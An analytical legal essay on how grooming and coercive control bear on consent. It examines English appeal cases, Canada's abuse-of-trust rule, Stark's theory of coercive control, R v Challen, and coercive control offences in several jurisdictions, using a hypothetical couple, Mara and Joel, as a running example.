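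The trial judge left the rape charge to the jury for several reasons. The girl was a vulnerable 8-year-old when she came to the school. She still boarded there after starting lessons at a mainstream school at 12, which suggested continuing problems and a lack of family affection and support. Taylor was 26 years older, lived on site and was responsible for her care. He started the sexual contact and sent for her when he wanted it. She said nothing to suggest a crush on him and never took the initiative. A second complainant described a very similar beginning, and a third gave a similar account. The judge added that young people without family love often see abuse as love, or as something worth enduring for affection, and that some people move on by taking responsibility for what happened to them.

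These reasons vary in strength. Who began the contact and who summoned whom are direct evidence of how free the girl was at the time. The other girls' accounts suggest that Taylor had a method, but they cannot show what this girl wanted. The remarks about love and responsibility are plausible, but they would fit almost anyone who looked back on an unequal relationship without complaint, and the judgment mentions no expert evidence that they applied to her.

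On appeal, Taylor's counsel accepted that grooming could vitiate consent but argued that there was no evidence of it here, and that the prosecution had to show that grooming had affected the girl's capacity to understand her decisions. The Court of Appeal thought the jury could properly have called Taylor's conduct grooming, but held that deciding whether the word applied was neither necessary nor sufficient, because it is imprecise. The jury had to consider all the evidence and decide whether they were sure that the girl had not genuinely consented.

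This avoids the psychologists' dispute over how to define grooming. But counsel's point about causation applies even without the label, because jurors still need a reason to think that Taylor's conduct or position affected this girl's choice. The appeal judges found one in her remark about never saying no. They said that an abuser may cause his victim "to perceive her own acquiescence as consent", and that the jury could treat the remark as a telling sign of this. The remark fits that reading, since someone describing a free choice might be expected to say that she had wanted to. The judges gave much less attention to her evidence that she had said yes.

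The jury had no lesser charge to consider for the intercourse, probably because the old offence of sex with a girl under 16 had to be prosecuted within twelve months. Counsel feared that the jurors were sure the intercourse had happened and was wrong, and had convicted Taylor of rape because they could not convict him of anything else for it. The appeal judges replied that, in their experience, jurors follow directions. The trial judge had told these jurors that sex with a girl under 16 is not rape merely because of her age, and that a complainant's saying "I consented" does not make it consent in law.

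### Agreement that lasts into adulthood

In *R v C* (2012), a man faced 18 charges of sexual offences against his stepdaughter, covering the period from when she was five until she was 25, according to LCCSA's short case note, *R v AC* (2012). He claimed that nothing sexual had happened before she turned 16 and that she had consented to everything afterwards. Mental Health Law Online's *C v R* (2012) records that the jury heard substantial evidence that she had apparently consented as an adult.

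According to the Crown Prosecution Service, the prosecution presented the complainant's prolonged childhood grooming by the defendant as the context in which the jury should assess her apparent consent as an adult. It did not argue that he had groomed her as an adult. The Court of Appeal approved this approach. Once the jurors were satisfied that he had abused her as a child, and that the abuse reflected and affected his control over her, they could find that her adult consent was not real and that he knew it.

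The order of proof gives a defendant some protection, because the jury has to find the childhood abuse proved before using it to draw conclusions about the adult relationship. It does not establish when a woman's agreement becomes her own again. Her age alone cannot establish that either, so the answer has to come from evidence of whether the control continued.

In Gray's case, the evidence of continuing control included thousands of messages. Gray had told the girl that without his protection she would die at the age of 23 years and three days, and that his angels would take revenge if she hurt him. She moved in with him at 16 and broke free at about 20. The trial judge at first doubted that the prosecution could prove rape because she had never explicitly said no. The prosecutor responded with a written summary of the grooming evidence, and the judge accepted that his concern was misplaced.

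Unlike Taylor's complainant, she denied in court that the sex had been consensual. Asked why, she said she would not have been there "if I didn't believe the things he had made me believe". The Court of Appeal treated this as overt evidence that she had not consented. But her answer seems to describe lies about the relationship, which often do not negate consent under the test in *BVA*. The judges in Robinson's appeal had also accepted that a seducer's false promises are not enough to negate consent.

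One way to reconcile these positions is to ask how the lies affected her freedom to refuse. A woman who has sex because of flattery can still refuse without fearing for her life, unlike a girl who believes that she will die without a man's protection. On this view, the jury could consider Gray's lies because he used them to take away that freedom, even if they would not have counted as deceptions about the sex. The judges did not discuss the deception cases, so this is an interpretation.

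### Grooming by other people

In *Rex v Sajid Adalat* (Court of Appeal, 2022), men other than the defendant had exploited the complainant, known as K, since she was about 13, giving her friendship, alcohol and cannabis and expecting sexual acts in return. Nobody alleged that Adalat had groomed her. In 2008 or 2009, when she was 15 or 16 and he was 32 or 33, he had sex with her in a car. She told the police that it was consensual, and in cross-examination she agreed that it was "fully consensual", that she had liked him and that she had been in control of her actions. The jury convicted him of rape, and he received seven years in prison.

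Adalat's counsel argued that his client had not groomed K and had not known that anyone else had. The Court of Appeal treated the other men's grooming as relevant to whether K had consented, because it had made getting into cars with men and submitting to sex seem normal to her. It treated Adalat's claimed ignorance as relevant only to whether he reasonably believed that she was consenting. On that question, the jury could consider that he was about twice her age, had taken no steps to check, and had told her at around that time that she had to do as she was told if she wanted to be with him.

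The prosecution does not have to show that the defendant himself made the complainant comply, and the pressure on her need not come from grooming. The Crown Prosecution Service cites a 2008 appeal in which a homeless girl had submitted to sex in exchange for money for food, and the Court of Appeal found enough evidence that she had not consented.

Proof that the defendant groomed the complainant makes it much harder for him to claim that he believed she was consenting. In Gray's appeal, the judges reasoned that the jury must have found that he had deliberately made the girl utterly dependent on him. They said it would then have been irrational for the jury to find that he reasonably believed in her consent.

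*R v Tahir Yasin & Ors*, decided by the Court of Appeal in January 2026, shows how hard it is for a defendant to have a case stopped because the complainant says she consented. The complainant was 14 or 15 and living in children's homes in Rotherham when she met Tahir Yasin in 2007. She described them as boyfriend and girlfriend and accepted in evidence that she had consented every time. At their first encounter she had refused oral sex but agreed to vaginal sex, which Yasin's counsel called a real-time exercise of choice. The trial judge nevertheless left the case to the jury, which convicted Yasin of eight rapes.

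The appeal judges refused him permission to appeal. They cited her account of being given drink and cocaine and of men swapping partners in a hotel. She later reflected that she had felt pressure and that alcohol made the sex easier, and she said nothing ever happened when they were sober. The judges thought this evidence conflicted with her acceptance that she had consented, and that a jury had to resolve the conflict.

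The judges described the issue as whether the girl had given "free and informed consent". The word "informed" does not appear in section 74 and is hard to reconcile with the Court of Appeal's narrow approach to deception. They may have meant only that a girl must understand what she is agreeing to. The decisions on Yasin and Adalat also carry less weight as precedent than the full appeal in Taylor's case, because they were refusals of permission to appeal.

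### Disagreeing with a witness about her own mind

The complainant in Taylor was a competent adult describing her own choices to a jury. She had not kept in touch with Taylor and had no obvious motive to protect him. The jury still decided she was wrong about whether she had consented. Rape law exists to protect people's freedom to decide whom they have sex with, so it is uncomfortable for a prosecution to depend on rejecting a woman's account of her own decision.

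Such a prosecution also risks being circular, because the complainant's evidence can support the charge whether or not she says she consented. If she denies consenting, the prosecution relies on her word, and if she says she consented, it can present her statement as a result of the grooming.

In Taylor's case, the Court of Appeal replied that a complainant's assertion of consent is "weighty evidence", but that other evidence may show it to be unreliable. Jurors treat all witnesses this way, and sometimes it helps the defendant. Watson, for example, could use his daughter's affectionate messages to challenge her evidence that she had been reluctant. By the same reasoning, jurors can weigh a woman's age, her dependence and the man's authority against her statement that she consented.

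Some complainants also use the word "consent" differently from the law. K told the police that she had "never been raped", explaining that she would not see something as rape if she had not struggled. She was a good witness to whether she had struggled, but she was wrong to think that not struggling ruled out rape. She also said that she had been too young to know what she was consenting to. A jury could believe everything she said about her own experience and still find that she had not consented in law. That is harder to say of Taylor's complainant, who told the jury that she had said yes and known what she was doing.

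However, she was 42 when she gave evidence about choices she had made between 14 and 16. She could be sincere about her memories and still misjudge how free she had been to refuse. Later reflection can mislead in either direction. The trial judge compared her with another complainant who had "reappraised" what Taylor did to her. It would be circular again to assume that a woman who changes her mind has seen the truth and that one who does not is still under her abuser's influence. The prosecution can avoid this by relying on facts that do not depend on either woman's reflections, such as Taylor's habit of summoning the girl to his classroom.

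Once a judge leaves such a case to the jury, the main safeguard is that jurors must be sure of guilt. Judges rarely stop these trials early, and the trial judge in Yasin's case noted that counsel had shown him no authority for doing so where a vulnerable person had been groomed. Jurors do not give reasons, so nobody can know whether Taylor's jury found that the girl had merely acquiesced or, as his counsel feared, convicted him of the only offence available. Robinson's acquittal on some counts is modest evidence that juries do not automatically treat grooming as proof.

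### Canada's rule on abuse of trust

Canadian prosecutors can sometimes avoid contradicting the complainant. Section 273.1 of the Criminal Code defines consent as voluntary agreement to the sexual activity in question, but under subsection (2)(c) there is no consent if the accused induced the complainant to take part by abusing a position of trust, power or authority. In a case like Taylor's, the prosecutor could accept that the girl had said yes and meant it. The prosecutor would have to prove that the deputy head held a position of authority over her, which would be easy, and that he had abused it to obtain her agreement.

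The Supreme Court of Canada considered this rule in *R v Snelgrove* (2019). An on-duty police officer had driven an intoxicated woman home and had sex with her there. She could not remember whether she had agreed, and the jury acquitted him. The Court upheld an order for a new trial because the trial judge had not explained the abuse-of-trust rule to the jury. It held that the prosecution did not have to prove coercion, because a person in a position of trust can obtain apparent consent by exploiting the feelings and confidence the relationship has created.

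A prosecutor who relies on this rule must still show how the accused obtained the complainant's agreement. If a pupil pursued her teacher, the defence could argue that her own feelings led to the sex and that he did not induce it by abusing his position. The rule is also less useful when someone else did the grooming. Adalat had no existing relationship with K, so a Canadian court might well have found that he had no position to abuse, even though the other men had affected her freedom to refuse.

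Unlike the English position-of-trust offences, the Canadian rule has no upper age limit, so it could apply to an adult like Mara. But Joel holds no office that gives him authority over her, so a court would have to decide whether managing her money and narrowing her social life had put him in a position of trust or power, and whether he had abused that position to obtain sex.

Mara's position in England would be weaker. The complainants in the cases of Robinson, Taylor, Gray, Adalat and Yasin, and the stepdaughter in *R v C*, had all been groomed or abused before they were adults. The principles in *Ali and Ashraf* can apply to adults who are vulnerable or immature, but Mara was neither when she met Joel. The complainant in *Sands* was an adult whose partner had allegedly worn her down, but she told the jury she had not wanted the sex. If a prosecutor charged Joel with rape and Mara testified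 that she had gladly agreed every time, the judge would have a much stronger reason to stop the trial.

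## Stark's theory of coercive control

Stark, who co-founded an early American shelter for abused women and worked as an expert witness, argued that acts like Joel's have to be judged together. A judge who looked at them one at a time would see a man who did the accounts, sulked when his partner went out and had opinions about bedtime. Stark set out his theory in *Coercive Control: How Men Entrap Women in Personal Life* (2007). He added chapters to it in 2023, the year before he died, according to a friend's obituary, *Women are safe only when they are free and equal*.

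### What counting assaults misses

Police and courts usually treat domestic violence as a series of separate assaults and grade each one by the injury it causes. Stark (2010), in an article also called *Coercive Control*, objected that this misses most of the harm. By his estimate, well over 90 per cent of assaults on partners cause no injury, but in a third to a half of cases they happen more than once a week, and abusive relationships last five to seven years on average. A woman whose partner slaps or shoves her twice a week for five years suffers about 520 assaults. An officer who attends the latest one may see only a slap and think her terror is exaggerated.

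Stark's more important objection was that most abusers do much more than hit their victims. He estimated that 60 to 80 per cent of victims who seek help also face several non-violent tactics. He divided the whole pattern of abuse into four parts and linked each to a right it violates.

| Tactic | What the abuser does | Right violated |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | Assaults his partner, often frequently and at a low level | Security |
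| Intimidation | Threatens, stalks, watches or sexually humiliates her | Dignity and life without fear |
| Isolation | Cuts her off from friends, family, colleagues and professional help | Autonomy |
| Control | Takes her money, food or transport, limits her speech and movement, and regulates her daily life | Liberty |

Stark considers what an abusive man does to a woman less important than what he prevents her from doing for herself. In *The Dangers of Dangerousness Assessment*, Stark (2013) estimated that up to one in four cases of coercive control involve little or no physical violence. However, he built the theory largely on his own court cases, and many of his figures describe people who had sought help, so the figures are a poor guide to couples who never come to anyone's attention.

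Stark also disliked the term "psychological abuse". A woman whose partner has taken her wages and her car depends on him, whatever she feels about it. Looking at that dependence is useful when a victim says that she agreed, because a court can find out who held the bank card without disputing what she says she felt.

### Microregulation and entrapment

Stark distinguished coercion, which uses force or threats to obtain a particular response, from control, which works indirectly. A research brief by CREVAWC (2022), a Canadian centre that studies violence against women and children, reproduces his 2007 definition of control. That definition includes monopolising vital resources, dictating choices, and "depriving a partner of supports needed to exercise independent judgement", which describes Joel well.

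Microregulation is control over the details of everyday conduct. Stark had clients who had to answer the phone by the third ring, write down every penny they spent, or vacuum until they could see lines in the carpet. The women knew there would be consequences for breaking even the rules that sound petty. Someone who lives under rules about the phone, the carpet, her clothes, her cooking and sex has few decisions left to make.

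Entrapment is the resulting condition, in which the victim lacks the practical means to refuse, resist or escape. Stark wrote in his 2007 book that outsiders, who often ask why she does not simply leave, are assuming that she is free to make up her mind between assaults. About 80 per cent of abused women in couples who are still together have left at least once, he wrote, and about half of those who use emergency shelters go back at least once. Leaving can also be dangerous. He cited figures showing that separated women were 25 times as likely to be hurt by a partner as married women. Part of that gap must arise because women are more likely to leave violent men, but his clients often told him they had never been more frightened than just after moving out.

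### How control produces agreement

Stark's examples show how an abuser can obtain agreement while rarely asking for it. *Slowly, Over Time, You Completely Lose Yourself* (Kassing and Collins, 2025) adds accounts from 15 women in Australia, recruited through an online survivors' group, who answered written questions about controlling partners. The order of events varies, but together the two sources suggest a typical course.

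The abuser takes over something his partner needs, such as her wages, so that she has to ask him for it. When asking brings humiliation, it is easier to stop wanting things. One woman in the Australian study, Jeanette, had to ask for money to buy personal items, and her partner humiliated her when she did.

He also makes it harder for the victim to see other people. Sophia "gradually stopped making arrangements" with friends because she was tired of justifying them to a partner who disapproved. Her partner did not need to forbid anything, and her friends could easily have concluded that she had lost interest in them. She lost the people best placed to tell her that his demands were strange.

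The abuser then sets rules. Once the victim knows what happens when she breaks one, he rarely has to punish her again, because she obeys before he asks. A visitor would think she keeps the house clean and goes to bed early because she likes to.

By the time an abuser wants something large from his victim, such as her signature or her flat, refusing may be worse for her than agreeing. Stark described a college student who hit her boyfriend with a hammer during one of his dozens of assaults on her and left him partly paralysed. She married him while on bail. His sister had apparently pressed her to, he had promised not to testify if she did, and she felt guilty that he could no longer earn a living. Those reasons are understandable, but she would have had none of them if he had not been assaulting her.

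A woman in this position may know that she agreed because she had no better option, as the complainant in *Sands* said she had. Others seem to lose that awareness. Ashley, another of the Australian women, said the little things add up until "you completely lose yourself, your independence, and your desire to make choices". A woman who no longer wants to choose may be telling the truth when she says she is content.

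Stark's theory explains the student better than it explains Ashley. Stark presented victims as rational people making the best of the options their abusers left them, and he complained that theories of trauma could discredit a woman's capacity for rational action, but Ashley described a change in herself. Fifteen volunteers who already regarded themselves as survivors cannot show how often such a change happens, and none of them was still content with her partner.

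In *How to tell a new story about battering* (2011), the sociologist Francesca Polletta looked for a way to present a woman as both a victim and someone who acts for herself. She suggested a story like Sleeping Beauty told in the first person, so that the heroine becomes a shrewd observer of her own entrapment. This could help a jury understand the student, but it would not help with Mara, who does not think she is trapped.

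### Prisoners of war and other models of coercion

Others had compared abused women with captives before Stark did. In 1957, the sociologist Albert Biderman described how captors in the Korean War had made American prisoners comply. The University of Strathclyde's *Biderman's Chart of Coercion* reproduces his list of methods. Isolation deprives the prisoner of the social support he needs to resist and makes him dependent on his captor. Monopolising his perception fixes his attention on his immediate situation and removes information that conflicts with the captor's demands. Occasional indulgences give him a reason to comply, and enforcing trivial demands gets him into the habit of complying.

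The trivial demands closely resemble microregulation. *Bidermans Chart of Coercion Applied to Domestic Violence*, an article for abuse survivors, credits Ann Jones, Susan Schechter and Stark with applying these ideas to domestic abuse. The comparison is limited because a prisoner of war knows that his guard is an enemy, while an abusive partner usually begins with the victim's love and trust. He also knows from living with her what she fears and whose opinion she values. This makes his control easier to establish and harder to prove.

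The psychologists Mary Ann Dutton and Lisa Goodman proposed a tighter model in 2005, in which coercion is a demand backed by a credible threat of something the victim wants to avoid. The abuser prepares for this by exploiting her weaknesses, wearing down her resistance and encouraging her attachment to him. He then watches whether she complies and punishes her if she does not. Dutton and Goodman later developed a questionnaire that measures demands, surveillance, coercive tactics and the victim's response separately.

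An investigator can use Dutton and Goodman's model to decide what to look for, but it is hard to apply to Joel, whose only threat was that he would be hurt. Stark's definition of control covers a man who takes over the money and lets his partner's friends drift away, so it fits Mara's case more easily, but it also comes closer to describing ordinary couples.

Another sociologist, Michael Johnson, distinguished two patterns that surveys had mixed together. Situational couple violence grows out of particular arguments and is often mutual. Intimate terrorism, his name for coercive control, is a lasting pattern of violence, intimidation, isolation and domination. The same slap or threat can occur in either, so a researcher has to know about the rest of the relationship to tell them apart.

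### How common it is

Estimates of how common coercive control is in abusive relationships vary widely. CREVAWC cites Johnson's figures, which put situational couple violence at 12 to 18 per cent of heterosexual relationships and intimate terrorism at 2 to 4 per cent. If no couple falls into both groups, intimate terrorism accounts for between a tenth and a quarter of the combined total. But *The Trauma and Mental Health Impacts of Coercive Control* (Lohmann, Cowlishaw and colleagues, 2023) cites research that found coercive control in up to 58 per cent of abusive relationships, and Stark's estimate for victims who seek help was even higher.

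Much of the difference probably comes from whom the researchers asked. A general survey includes couples who had one violent argument and never called anyone, whereas people in a shelter are there because they needed to escape. Definitions also matter, because both of Johnson's categories involve violence and so would exclude a relationship like Mara's.

Measuring control is also difficult. The long-established Conflict Tactics Scale does not separate coercive control from other abuse, and Lohmann and colleagues excluded studies that relied on it alone. A better instrument, the Psychological Maltreatment of Women Inventory, has a separate set of questions about dominance and isolation. But such questionnaires mostly record whether particular acts happened, and may not show whether a threat was part of a lasting pattern or was shouted once during an argument.

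Stark preferred the Women's Experience with Battering scale, a questionnaire about the victim's own experience of the relationship, to a checklist of dangerous acts because he thought it measured entrapment far more accurately. This preference is hard to reconcile with his claim that control creates dependence regardless of how the victim feels, since a woman who had been thoroughly controlled but felt content might well score low.

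### Trauma, depression and homicide

If coercive control is the most damaging form of abuse, as Stark believed, its victims might be expected to have the worst mental health. Lohmann and colleagues tested this by searching for every study that had measured both. They found 68 and combined the results of 45. Coercive control had a correlation of 0.32 with symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and 0.27 with depression. A correlation of 0.32 means that differences in coercive control account for about a tenth of the differences in PTSD symptoms.

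The researchers had predicted that these links would be stronger than those for psychological abuse in general, but they were not. The corresponding correlations for psychological abuse were 0.34 and 0.33, and an earlier review found 0.34 and 0.25 for physical violence. Lohmann and colleagues suggested that the questionnaires overlap too much to separate control from other abuse, or that they fail to capture entrapment. That may be right, but coercive control may also be no worse for mental health than other abuse, and the existing studies cannot settle which explanation is correct. They also measured abuse and symptoms at the same time, so they cannot show that one caused the other.

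The evidence is thinnest for the harm that Ashley described. Complex PTSD, a diagnosis for people who have lived through prolonged trauma, includes a damaged view of oneself as well as the usual symptoms of PTSD. The review's search, which ended in May 2021, found only one study that measured both complex PTSD and coercive control. In that study of 147 women in shelters, the correlation between the two was 0.23.

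Stark's argument did not depend on a strong link with illness, because he thought the main harm was the loss of liberty. A woman who is not allowed to spend her wages has lost liberty even if her health does not suffer. But he argued that control predicts lethal danger. He cited an American study by Nancy Glass and Jacquelyn Campbell, in which a high level of control was associated with a ninefold increase in the risk that an abuser would kill his partner, where there was also a gun and a threat of separation. The underlying risk was very small. By Stark's figures, partners or former partners killed about 989 of an estimated 14.5 million abused women in the United States in 2009.

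### Whether the theory is about men's power over women

Stark thought coercive control was something men did to women, and that it worked because women were already unequal. In his account, men turned to it when women gained rights and money of their own and violence alone was no longer enough to dominate them. The rules men imposed were mostly about housework, dress, childcare and sex, which tradition had already assigned to women, and this was one reason nobody noticed the rules. Stark accepted that women also assault their partners, sometimes to control them. But he claimed that, outside prisons and similar institutions, men experience nothing comparable to women's entrapment.

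The evidence supports part of this. CREVAWC cites several studies to show that men and women are equally likely to use situational violence, but that men are more likely to use coercive control. The claim that men experience nothing comparable is much harder to defend. Only three of the 68 studies that Lohmann and colleagues found had recruited men alone, so researchers have barely studied men's experience of coercive control. CREVAWC also cites research that found intimate terrorism in a "sizeable minority" of same-sex relationships, where a man's traditional power over his wife cannot explain it. A defender of Stark could plausibly say that age, money or immigration status plays the same part in those couples, but that turns his theory into one about unequal power in general, of which men's power over women is the most common example.

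In *Rethinking Coercive Control*, Stark (2009) responded to a group of articles about his book. He observed that his critics had concentrated on what his analysis meant for intervention, which the book covered only briefly. He maintained his position on gender, writing that because coercive control was so closely linked to inequality, campaigners should focus on domination, put freedom alongside safety and openly support feminism.

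The account of how control produces agreement does not depend on this dispute. A woman could take control of her husband's money, friendships and daily routine in the same way, and he might come to agree to much the same things.

### Telling control from an unequal relationship

Stark distinguished coercive control from the inequality found in many couples, where one partner earns most of the money, makes most of the decisions and dislikes the other's friends. He argued that "inequality should not be confused with subordination". He pointed out that American women still faced serious inequality but routinely ended bad relationships for much less than violence. On this view, a wife who lets her husband handle the money is not under his control if she could take that role back.

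Stark gave a fuller definition in evidence that appears in the Court of Appeal's *Challen, R. v* (2019). He said that abusers use "non-consensual, non-reciprocal tactics" over a long period to dominate a partner. They make her comply by frightening her and denying her the rights, resources and liberties she would need to refuse.

An outsider can check whether tactics are reciprocal. Joel decides what Mara spends, and a court could ask whether he accounts to her for his own spending. "Non-consensual" is harder to apply, because Mara accepted each of Joel's suggestions. If her acceptance takes his conduct outside the definition, the theory does not cover agreement that an abuser has cultivated. Otherwise, there must be some reason to discount her acceptance, and Stark's definition does not supply one.

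Another difficulty is that Stark described victims as paralysed by fear, even in cases without violence, while Mara seems to fear nothing worse than Joel's disappointment. She may therefore fall outside Stark's theory, although Joel's isolation of her and control of her money fit it closely. The best evidence would be how Joel reacted when she said no. A devoted partner might sulk for an evening if she asked for her bank card, but he would hand it over. Mara has stopped asking after two years, so nobody knows what Joel would do.

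### R v Challen

The appeal in which Stark gave that definition concerned Sally Challen, who met her husband Richard when she was 15 and he was 22. In August 2010, she killed him with a hammer, hitting him at least 20 times. The prosecution told the jury that she was jealous and had planned the killing. The jury rejected her defence of diminished responsibility and convicted her of murder.

Months earlier, she had left him, moved into a house of her own and started divorce proceedings. She then asked for a reconciliation, and he agreed on condition that she accept a post-nuptial agreement with terms that were bad for her. A solicitor advised caution, but she accepted, and later told the police she had been prepared to do so even if his terms were unfair. Her sons said their father had controlled her, and a cousin said that he pulled the strings and she danced. But she had a responsible job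 and money from an inheritance, so she did not obviously lack the means to live without him. No court had to decide whether she had agreed freely.

At her appeal in 2019, her lawyers argued that psychiatrists and lawyers had not understood coercive control at the time of the trial. They explained in *Coercive control post Challen* that they wanted the court to consider her "social and personal entrapment", and not just the psychological effects of separate violent incidents. The judges heard Stark's evidence before deciding whether to admit it, and then declined to do so.

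The Court of Appeal held that coercive control is not in itself a defence to murder. It is relevant only if it helps to establish provocation or diminished responsibility, either of which reduces murder to manslaughter. The judges said that, on the facts before them, the general theory would not have been a ground of appeal on its own. They quashed the conviction because a psychiatrist, Gwen Adshead, had since diagnosed the appellant with a personality disorder and a severe mood disorder. They thought Adshead could explain how an abusive relationship might have interacted with these conditions, so they did not need Stark's evidence.

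They did accept that there was enough independent evidence from the time to support the claim that the relationship was abusive. They expressed no view on whether it amounted to coercive control, and ordered a retrial. The retrial never took place, because prosecutors accepted her guilty plea to manslaughter on the ground of diminished responsibility. Solicitors Journal's *Provocation and coercive control* gives her sentence as nine years and four months.

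Challen won her appeal because of a diagnosis, which is awkward for Stark's theory. *Re-Presenting Woman Battering* (Stark, 1995) had criticised defences based on battered woman syndrome and PTSD as potentially demeaning, and had urged lawyers to concentrate on what the abuser did. Challen's own counsel argued that her disorder made her vulnerable to control because she could not exist independently of her husband. But Stark had written in 2007 that researchers had found no psychological trait that led any substantial group of women into abusive relationships or kept them there.

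The judgment concerns defences to murder, so it does not prevent a court from using a pattern of control as evidence that someone's consent was not genuine. But it does leave the law lopsided. Controlling a partner has been a crime in England since 2015, and a man can be imprisoned for it, yet his control is not in itself a defence for the woman if she kills him.

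## The coercive control offences, element by element

The English offence of controlling or coercive behaviour, in section 76 of the *Serious Crime Act 2015*, covers a pattern of conduct, so acts that would be lawful on their own can together amount to a crime. A jury can convict only if it is sure of four things. The defendant must have behaved in a controlling or coercive way repeatedly or continuously, and he and the victim must have been personally connected at the time. His behaviour must have had a serious effect on her, and he must have known, or ought to have known, that it would. The maximum sentence is five years.

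### The elements of section 76

Section 76 does not define "controlling" or "coercive", or specify how often behaviour must occur to count as repeated. Academic work would not settle the meaning of the two words either. *Criminalisation of Coercive Control* (Fitz-Gibbon, Walklate and Meyer, 2020) cites research that identified 22 definitions of coercive control. A husband who always chooses the holiday is controlling in the everyday sense, and the offence excludes him mainly through its other elements.

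Two people are personally connected if they are relatives, if they both have or had a parental role towards the same child, or if they are or have been married, engaged, civil partners or in an intimate relationship. Until April 2023, former partners and relatives counted only if they lived together. Section 68 of the *Domestic Abuse Act 2021* removed that condition, so the offence now covers a man who keeps controlling his ex-wife from another address. It does not cover a friend, an employer or the leader of a religious group, however much control they have over someone. Parents and others responsible for a child under 16 cannot commit the offence against that child.

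The prosecution can prove a serious effect in two ways. It can show that the behaviour made the victim fear, on at least two occasions, that violence would be used against her, or that it caused her serious alarm or distress that had a substantial adverse effect on her usual day-to-day activities. The second test is not met if she was badly distressed but carried on as before, or if she gave up her job and her friends without feeling any distress about it.

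The word "usual" is hard to apply when the control has lasted for years. Someone who has not chosen her own bedtime or seen a friend since her wedding may have few usual activities left for distress to disrupt. The sensible comparison is with her life before the control began, although section 76 does not specify this.

The defendant can be guilty without intending any harm if a reasonable person with the same information would have known that the behaviour would have a serious effect. This works against an abuser who has studied his partner closely, because the jury can consider everything he knew about what frightens or upsets her.

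A defendant has a defence if he believed he was acting in the victim's best interests and his behaviour was reasonable in all the circumstances. Once there is enough evidence to raise the defence, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. The defence would protect a wife who takes away her husband's bank cards because he has dementia and keeps paying fraudsters. A sincere belief is not enough, because many controlling people believe they know best. A defendant also cannot use the defence for behaviour that made the victim fear violence.

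### How the victim's agreement still matters

Section 76 does not mention consent, so the prosecution does not have to disprove it, whereas in a rape trial it does. Showing that a woman agreed to hand over her wages is therefore not in itself a defence. The offence fits cultivated agreement better than Stark's definition of coercive control, which is limited to "non-consensual" tactics.

Her agreement can still defeat the charge indirectly. If she was glad to hand over her wages, doing so may not have distressed her, and without distress or fear there is no serious effect. The defence can also use her agreement to show that the arrangement was reasonable. Many couples decide that the better organised partner should look after the money, and a jury would be right to consider whether this couple decided it together.

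Section 76 is therefore quite different from a status rule. The court considers how the woman felt instead of whether she chose to comply. This helps a woman who gave in and was miserable, because nobody has to decide whether giving in amounted to consent, but it does not help a woman whose partner has brought her to feel content.

### Scotland, Ireland and Australia

The *Domestic Abuse (Scotland) Act 2018* defines the offence differently. It requires a course of abusive behaviour, on at least two occasions, towards a partner or former partner. A reasonable person would have to consider the behaviour likely to cause physical harm or psychological harm, which includes fear, alarm and distress. The defendant must have intended such harm or been reckless about causing it. The prosecution does not have to prove that the victim suffered harm.

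The Scottish definition of abusive behaviour closely resembles Stark's account of coercive control. Besides violence and threats, it includes behaviour that is meant or likely to make the victim dependent or subordinate, isolate her from friends and other support, control or monitor her daily activities, restrict her freedom of action, or frighten, humiliate or punish her. The defendant has a defence if his behaviour was reasonable in the particular circumstances.

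Ireland's coercive control offence, section 39 of the Domestic Violence Act 2018, is closer to the English model. The victim must have suffered a serious effect, defined in nearly the same words as in section 76, except that fear of violence need not arise on two occasions. A reasonable person must also consider the behaviour likely to have that effect, and the defendant must have acted "knowingly and persistently". The section contains no specific best-interests defence.

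In New South Wales, the *Crimes Legislation Amendment (Coercive Control) Act 2022* requires proof that the defendant intended to coerce or control his partner. It also requires that a reasonable person would consider his conduct likely to cause fear of violence, or a serious adverse impact on her capacity for some or all of her ordinary activities, whether or not it did. The jury must assess the behaviour as a whole.

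Queensland's offence comes from its *Criminal Law (Coercive Control and Affirmative Consent) and Other Legislation Amendment Act* (2024) and applies to conduct from 26 May 2025. It also requires an intention to coerce or control, but it defines harm far more broadly, as any detrimental effect on someone's physical, emotional, financial, psychological or mental wellbeing. The conduct need only be reasonably likely to cause harm. Economic abuse and unreasonable surveillance count whether or not the victim knew about them. A defendant who says his conduct was reasonable has to prove it, whereas in the other jurisdictions with such a defence the prosecution has to disprove it. The law firm Hall Payne explains in *More coercive control law changes in Queensland from May 2025* that the offence covers family members and unpaid carers as well as partners.

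| Jurisdiction | Must the prosecution prove actual harm? | Mental state | Relationships covered | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Yes, fear of violence at least twice, or serious alarm or distress that disrupts daily life | Knew or ought to have known that the behaviour would have a serious effect | Current and former partners, relatives, people with a parental role towards the same child | 5 years |
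| Ireland | Yes, fear of violence, or serious alarm or distress that disrupts daily life | Acted knowingly and persistently | Current and former partners | 5 years |
| Scotland | No, likely physical or psychological harm is enough | Intended harm or was reckless about it | Current and former partners | 14 years |
| New South Wales | No, likely fear of violence or likely serious impact on capacity for daily activities is enough | Intended to coerce or control | Current and former partners | 7 years |
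| Queensland | No, likely harm of almost any kind is enough | Intended to coerce or control | Current and former partners, family members, unpaid carers | 14 years |

A son who takes over his elderly mother's pension and turns away her visitors could commit the English or Queensland offence, but not the Scottish, Irish or New South Wales one.

The two Australian states dropped the need for actual harm but require more proof of the defendant's state of mind. This may be easier to prove than it seems, because intending to control someone is different from intending to hurt her. A man who tells the police that he kept his wife at home for her own good has nearly admitted the intention to control her, and would have to rely on the defence of reasonableness. The intention is much harder to prove against a man who never gave an order. Scotland requires neither actual harm nor an intention to control,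 and makes up for this mainly by limiting the offence to partners.

The Canadian Criminal Code provisions discussed so far contain no comparable offence. Canada's House of Commons passed a coercive control bill in 2024, but it lapsed before the Senate passed it. The government included a new version in Bill C-16 in December 2025. South Australia's government also introduced a coercive control bill in 2024.

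### Joel under the English and Scottish offences

Most of section 76 fits Joel's case. He and Mara are in an intimate relationship, and a jury could find his hold over her money and daily routine controlling.

The charge would probably fail on serious effect. Mara has never feared violence, and she says she is content. A prosecutor could look for earlier distress, perhaps in messages she sent when her friends stopped inviting her, and argue that it changed how she lived. But the jury would have to be sure that she had suffered serious distress even though she denied it. In *Taylor*, the jury rejected a woman's statement that she had consented, but that question depended partly on how the law defines consent. Whether Mara was distressed depends only on what she felt, and she is by far the best witness to that.

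Perversely, Joel would be easier to convict if he had been less gentle and patient in bringing Mara round, so that she cried over her lost friends and dreaded asking for money. A defender of section 76 could answer that a criminal court should not imprison a man for making someone content, and that distress is the best available evidence that an arrangement is oppressive. This answer is persuasive for most couples, but it assumes that people who are losing their freedom will notice and mind.

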